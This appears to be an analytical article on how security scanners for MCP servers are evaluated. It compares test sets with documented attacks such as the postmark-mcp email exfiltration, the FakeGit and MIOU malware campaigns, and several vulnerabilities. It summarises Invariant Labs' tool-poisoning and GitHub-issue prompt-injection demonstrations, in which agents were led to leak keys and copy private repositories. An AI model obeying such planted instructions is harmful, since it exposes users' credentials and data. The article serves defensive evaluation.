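A scanner may report no problem because it examined the server and found none, or because it never examined the server. Schipper observes that security dashboards usually show both cases in green. Schipper runs MCP Observatory, a public index that on 6 September 2026 listed 74,101 servers and had read the source code of 66,212. If a server's code is unread, the index replaces a good grade with "insufficient evidence", as it did for 1,944 servers. Another 101 servers with unread code had a poor grade, which can only get worse.

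Every large collection loses servers along the way.

| Study | Servers listed | Servers examined | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schipper | 74,101 | 66,212 | 89% |
| northecho | 1,595 | 1,139 | 71% |
| Kraishan | 21,643 | 14,353 | 66% |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 | About 31,000 | 46% |

The losses have ordinary causes, such as deleted repositories, unparseable code, or unsupported languages, but they distort the results if evaluators count the missing servers as clean. If a scanner catches 90% of the attacks in the servers it examines but examines only 46% of the servers, it catches about 41% of all attacks, assuming attacks are equally common in the rest.

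Kraishan leaves servers without code out of every percentage, which avoids most of this problem, but its claim about tool poisoning still includes servers whose tool descriptions the scanner could not read. The study reports no poisoning in 14,353 servers and gives an upper limit of 0.027% for its prevalence. The poisoning check reads tool descriptions, but the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. For the rest, "no poisoning found" mostly means that the scanner had no description to read. Using only the 4,238 repositories raises the upper limit to about 0.09%, and that limit still covers only poisoning whose wording matches the scanner's patterns.

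A server can also change after the scan. According to Kraishan, 51% of the registry's servers with more than one version had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. Among those that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to find the description a tool had on the day of the scan. Schipper's index listed 20,417 grades as stale.

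Hand-checked labels can go out of date when a server's code or tool definitions change. An evaluator who later reruns a scanner on the same server names may be scanning different text, and a new alert may correctly flag a change that the old label doesn't cover. Reviewers can keep such mismatches from going unnoticed by saving the exact tool definitions and code commit with each verdict, along with the rule they applied and a note of anything the scanner failed to read.

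## Documented attacks compared with the test sets

The MCP server postmark-mcp became malicious after people had come to trust it. Its developer copied the code of the official server for Postmark, an email service, and published it under the same name on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. According to the security company Koi, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. The Hacker News (2025) dates that release to 17 September 2025 and reports that researchers consider the package the first malicious MCP server found in the wild.

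Since then, security firms and reporters have documented enough attacks to compare with the test sets. It is useful to compare them by where the harmful part was, because that determines which scanners could have detected it.

### Attacks in the wild

The largest known campaign, FakeGit, barely involved MCP. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in the campaign. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or agent skills, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. Their installation instructions told the reader to download a ZIP file and run its contents. One repository advertised 263 tools for the data platform Databricks, but its ZIP file held only a launcher, a renamed program for running scripts, and a script disguised as an icon file. Running the launcher installed SmartLoader, which fetches other malware, and then StealC, which steals passwords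 and active login sessions.

A scanner pointed at that ZIP file would find no server to start and no tool definitions to read, so the lack of an alert would not be evidence that the file was safe.

Straiker, another security company, found an earlier case in which attackers copied a legitimate MCP server for the Oura health ring, added malware, and submitted the copy to the directory MCP Market. That attack also delivered StealC.

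The servers in a newer campaign, MIOU, run their malware as soon as an AI agent starts them. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) covers the campaign, which the security firm Apiiro reported in late November. Two servers posed as helpers for traders on the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. On a Windows machine, a hidden task fetched encrypted malware before the agent had called any tool. Part of the malware replaces any crypto address the user copies with one belonging to the attackers. Those addresses had received about $49,900, although nobody knows how much of it came from victims.

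Snyk's scanner also starts local servers, so scanning one of these could infect the machine. In Apiiro's test, the malware arrived about 18 seconds after the first start, which included installing the server's dependencies, and about 7 seconds after a later one. The scanner's default limit is ten seconds, so the malware might not arrive until a second scan.

In other incidents, attackers broke into legitimate software. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that intruders compromised 56 customer projects through a flaw in the MCP server of the hosting company Mittwald. According to the company's timeline, which Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mittwald*, the attacker first tried the flaw on 21 October 2026 and exploited it on 27 October, and Mittwald noticed on 4 November. It is unclear whether the fault was in Mittwald's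 own code or in the open-source MCP libraries.

EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) describes an intrusion at the company Chainstack, where an MCP server in the development environment required no authentication and had full administrative rights. The attacker later reached a production database. In September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an MCP flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026) explains that the flaw was in LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to language models. LiteLLM's MCP endpoint could substitute an empty authentication record for a real one.

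### Demonstrations by researchers

The best-known demonstrations all came from Invariant Labs in spring 2025. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* describes the first, in which a calculator tool's description made the code editor Cursor hand over the user's private login key. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a harmless trivia tool's definition changed after approval. In the GitHub demonstration, Invariant Labs planted instructions in a public issue, a report that anyone can file against a project. An agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server read the issue and copied information from private repositories into a public one. Neither the server nor its tool definitions were malicious, so the attack reached the model only through data that a tool returned.

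OX Security's disclosure of April 2026 concerns the commands in a host's configuration that start local servers. Anyone who can change them can run a program of their choice. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists several ways of doing this:

- Some products let a stranger enter the command on a settings page.
- Flowise and Upsonic allowed only certain programs, but callers could get around this with the argument trick that windshock tested.
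- In the code editor Windsurf, text on a web page could make the AI rewrite the configuration without any action by the user.
- DocsGPT hid the local option from its settings page but still accepted it in an altered network request.

According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, Anthropic declined to change the protocol, called the behaviour expected, and said that developers are responsible for checking the input. For a test set, OX's and Anthropic's views can both be partly right. Every local server depends on the risky ability to run a configured command, but a product that lets a stranger choose that command has a flaw.

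Labels copied from a disclosure also need checking. OX's summary gives the products Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, but its advisory gives Jaaz a different one.

Two demonstrations from late 2026 involve code that the server's own developer did not write. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in the official Python library that lets a malicious server redirect a login exchange and steal the credentials. The flaw was fixed in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) covers tests by the security company Corelight in which servers pinned to one version still silently downloaded new versions of the packages they depend on.

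### Where the harm lay

The last column of the table lists test sets with an attack in the same place as the documented one, though the wording or code may not be similar.

| Case | Seen in the wild or shown by researchers | Where the harmful part lay | Test sets with something like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' calculator, April 2025 | Researchers | Tool definition | DVMCP challenge 2, MCPTox, Zhao and colleagues' servers |
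| Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, April 2025 | Researchers | Tool definition, after a later update | DVMCP challenge 4 |
| Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, May 2025 | Researchers | Returned data | DVMCP challenge 6, Zhao and colleagues' servers with misleading tool output |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Wild | Package code, after a later update | Tampered servers in the kernel-level study |
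| Copied Oura server, reported February 2026 | Wild | Package code or a separate launcher | No MCP set; PkgRadar's malicious packages come closest |
| FakeGit, peak in April 2026 | Wild | A downloaded file with no server in it | No MCP set; PkgRadar's malicious packages come closest |
| OX Security's launch commands, April 2026 | Researchers | Configuration, and the host's handling of it | windshock's ten configuration files, Zhao and colleagues' launch configurations |
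| LiteLLM, listed September 2026 | Wild | Authentication code | windshock's lab, for missing authentication |
| Python library flaw, September 2026 | Researchers | Client library code | CVE-based sets that include client and library flaws |
| Mittwald, October 2026 | Wild | Code of an honest server or its library | CVE-based sets |
| Chainstack, reported November 2026 | Wild | Configuration | windshock's lab, for missing authentication |
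| Changing dependencies, November 2026 | Researchers | A later update to another package | None |
| MIOU, reported November 2026 | Wild | Start-up code | Zhao and colleagues' start-up code servers |

A scanner that read only tool definitions and never made a mistake could catch the calculator and, if it scanned again after the definition changed, the WhatsApp demonstration. It would miss the other 11 cases, including all seven attacks seen in the wild.

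Zhao and colleagues and the kernel-level study planted attacks in code as well as text, but their test sets are small, while MCPTox has well over a thousand poisoned descriptions. An average over all available items would therefore mostly measure how well scanners detect poisoned descriptions, a type of attack that none of the seven incidents used.

### Demonstrations and crime

One explanation is that the test sets follow what researchers find interesting. Hiding an instruction in a tool description is new and specific to AI agents, while most observed attacks use older methods, such as fake downloads, altered packages and unprotected services. Criminals also have a practical reason to prefer code, because a local server runs with the user's permissions and its code can read a private file directly, without persuading a model that may refuse. Hand checks of public servers found almost no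 malicious descriptions, which also fits this explanation.

The known incidents are a biased sample. Malware leaves files on disk, and stolen cryptocurrency leaves public payment records, which Apiiro used to trace the money. An agent that obeys a poisoned description may leave only an ordinary tool call, such as an email with an attachment, so the victim has little reason to investigate. The sample also depends on what the reporting companies look for. Koi watches packages for changes in behaviour, and Island and Apiiro traced networks of fake repositories.

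Even well-resourced investigators took a long time to understand some of these cases. The first payments to MIOU's addresses arrived in February 2026, and Apiiro published its report in late November. Public threat feeds already included the operation but labeled its malware as StealC. Apiiro concluded that the label was wrong because the malware used different cryptography and a different configuration format. A test set that took its malware labels from those feeds would have contained the same error.

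The sample is also too small to show that poisoned descriptions are rare. Even if the seven attacks were a random sample, finding no poisoned descriptions would be compatible with up to about 35% of all attacks using them (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Attackers have at least tried to manipulate models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy systems run by the security company Wiz recorded prompt injection, along with command execution, credential theft and cryptocurrency mining.

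Anyone can also copy a published payload, such as Invariant Labs' calculator description, into a new server, so a scanner should catch these payloads even if no criminal has used them yet. A test on published payloads measures protection against this kind of copying, but not recall on attacks in general.

The incidents justify adding more start-up code, altered packages and launch configurations to the test sets, but they don't justify removing poisoned descriptions. They also can't provide reliable weights for combining the attack types into one score. If evaluators weighted by number of repositories, FakeGit's 800 would dominate the score, although many of them share one design. Evaluators can avoid choosing weights by reporting recall separately for each place where an attack can hide.

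Attacks through returned data are a harder problem. Song, Shen and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in their 2025 paper *Beyond the Protocol*. Malicious instructions in outside content fetched by a tool succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 64% for instructions in the tool's own description. These models are now old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Whatever the rates, a scanner that runs before installation can't read a web page the attacker hasn't written yet. At best it can warn that a tool reads untrusted content, which is risky but common in legitimate tools.

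### Uploading a suspicious server to three directories

In the same study, Song and colleagues tested how server directories screen submissions in practice. They built a server with one weather tool and submitted it to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. The tool called a function whose name differed by one letter from that of a normal weather function, and they used blank lines to push the suspicious function far down the file. All three directories accepted the server without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

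This is limited evidence because the suspicious function did nothing harmful. The researchers left it harmless for ethical reasons and stated in the README that the server simulated malicious behaviour. An automated code scanner that reported no dangerous behaviour would have been correct. The test does show that nobody at Glama, and no program it used, acted on a README that openly described malicious intent. But the test covered only one server, so it can't give a detection rate for any of the three.

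The directories also had little to inspect at upload, because they did not host the code and mainly asked for a name and a GitHub address. They had no control over what the owner put at that address after approval.

Song and colleagues also asked 20 people, most of whom worked or studied in AI or software, to find malicious servers on a simulated directory. Before any warning, 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server for a travel-planning agent. The researchers then told them that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked which ones. Added together, the individual results come to 23 correct identifications out of a possible 80, or 29%. Somebody who named four servers at random would on average find 4/13 of the malicious ones, or 31%. The comparison is imperfect, because the paper doesn't report how many harmless servers people accused, and a cautious person may have named fewer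 than four. Still, the result suggests that a quick human review may not be a reliable way to label public servers as harmless in a test set.

### Screening since 2025

Later evidence, mostly from companies that sell security products, suggests that directories have improved little. In its 2026 research, OX Security submitted a harmless trial server to 11 directories, and nine accepted it. Its *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the server, which leaves the result at the eleventh directory unexplained. GitHub's refusal doesn't prove that a scanner detected anything, since a registry that admits only selected servers would also have refused.

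Real malware reached the directories too. In July 2026, Island reported more than 600 listings of FakeGit repositories across public registries, including Glama and MCP.so, two of the three that Song and colleagues had tested. Glama's page for a fake Gmail server reproduced the attackers' installation instructions, including the link to the malicious file. Island couldn't tell whether attackers had submitted the listings or the registries had collected them automatically, but either way, screening hadn't kept them out by the time Island found them. Island doesn't name Smithery, so its report doesn't show whether that directory has changed.

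In October, *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX Security contributed to The Hacker News, reported no vetting across 15,465 servers in five registries. Its claim that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent of Google's old Android malware scanner is too broad, given OX's own result for GitHub's managed registry. But the article identifies a gap that better upload checks wouldn't close, because a remote server can run different code from what is in its public repository. Six of the servers' hostnames were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and a new owner would receive requests from every agent still connected to the old address.

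*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes other ways to take over a harmless server. MCP.so could leak the tokens that owners use to manage their listings, and an attacker could claim a GitHub account name that its owner had given up. In each case, the listing was harmless when someone reviewed it and its author never intended harm, so a server labelled by its original author's intent would still count as harmless after the takeover.

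Popular servers are not necessarily harmless. Apiiro tried 54 GitHub searches, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories measured, 1,222 looked like a batch of fake accounts. An evaluator who uses the top search results or the most-starred servers as harmless controls could therefore include malware, and would then count a scanner's correct detection as a false positive.

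### Running old scanners on real attacks

A retrospective test runs a scanner on a real malicious server, using a version of the scanner released before the attack became public. This avoids the usual objection to testing with published payloads, that the scanner's makers could have written rules for those attacks.

The closest result so far comes from Koi, which says that its risk engine flagged postmark-mcp when version 1.0.16 changed the package's behaviour, and that its researchers then confirmed the theft. Detecting a real, previously unreported attack is stronger evidence than any score on a training server. But Koi doesn't give the engine's version or say how many harmless updates the engine flagged in the same period. Companies also have a reason to publish the attacks they catch and not the ones they miss. Koi's claim that no traditional security tool would have flagged the change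 is plausible, but the company reports no test of other tools.

Koi says that version 1.0.16 differs from 1.0.15 only by the added line, so the tool definitions should be the same in both. A scanner that reads only definitions must then flag both versions or pass both, and a program that fingerprints definitions to catch rug pulls would report no change. Cisco's behavioural engine has a better chance of detecting the change because it compares a tool's documentation with its code, and the documentation for an email tool would not mention a hidden recipient.

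Evaluators can test scanners that read code on all 16 versions. The 15 earlier versions are unusually good controls because they have the same author and almost the same code as 1.0.16, which contains the attack. A scanner that flags only 1.0.16 has detected the malicious change, while one that flags every tool able to send email would also raise 15 false alerts, giving it a precision of 6%.

The cut-off date for the scanner should be the date of disclosure. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, dates from 26 September 2025, nine days after the malicious release. A careful evaluator would choose a scanner from before the release on 17 September and record the training cutoff of any language model the scanner uses. Products that depend on a cloud service are harder to test this way. For example, the older release of Snyk's analysis service is dated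 only "September 2025", so it could come from before or after the attack.

Attack code also becomes unavailable. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm, so a tester needs a copy that somebody saved. MIOU's servers download their malware when they start, and once the attackers' machines go offline, a scanner that monitors the running server may record only a failed connection. Island published the list of repositories and the fingerprints of the ZIP files, so evaluators can confirm that a saved copy is the original. Evaluators also need to save the dependencies. If a server downloads newer packages each time it starts, as in Corelight's tests, two evaluators who record the same server version may be testing different code.

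Even a complete collection would contain only four campaigns that used malicious or fake MCP servers: postmark-mcp, the Oura copy, FakeGit and MIOU. Catching all four would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a recall below about 47% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). That bound would be lower if the same people ran the Oura copy and FakeGit, which both delivered StealC. Testing more of FakeGit's repositories would not help much, because a rule that recognises the launcher, the renamed program and the disguised script would catch any repository that uses the same package.
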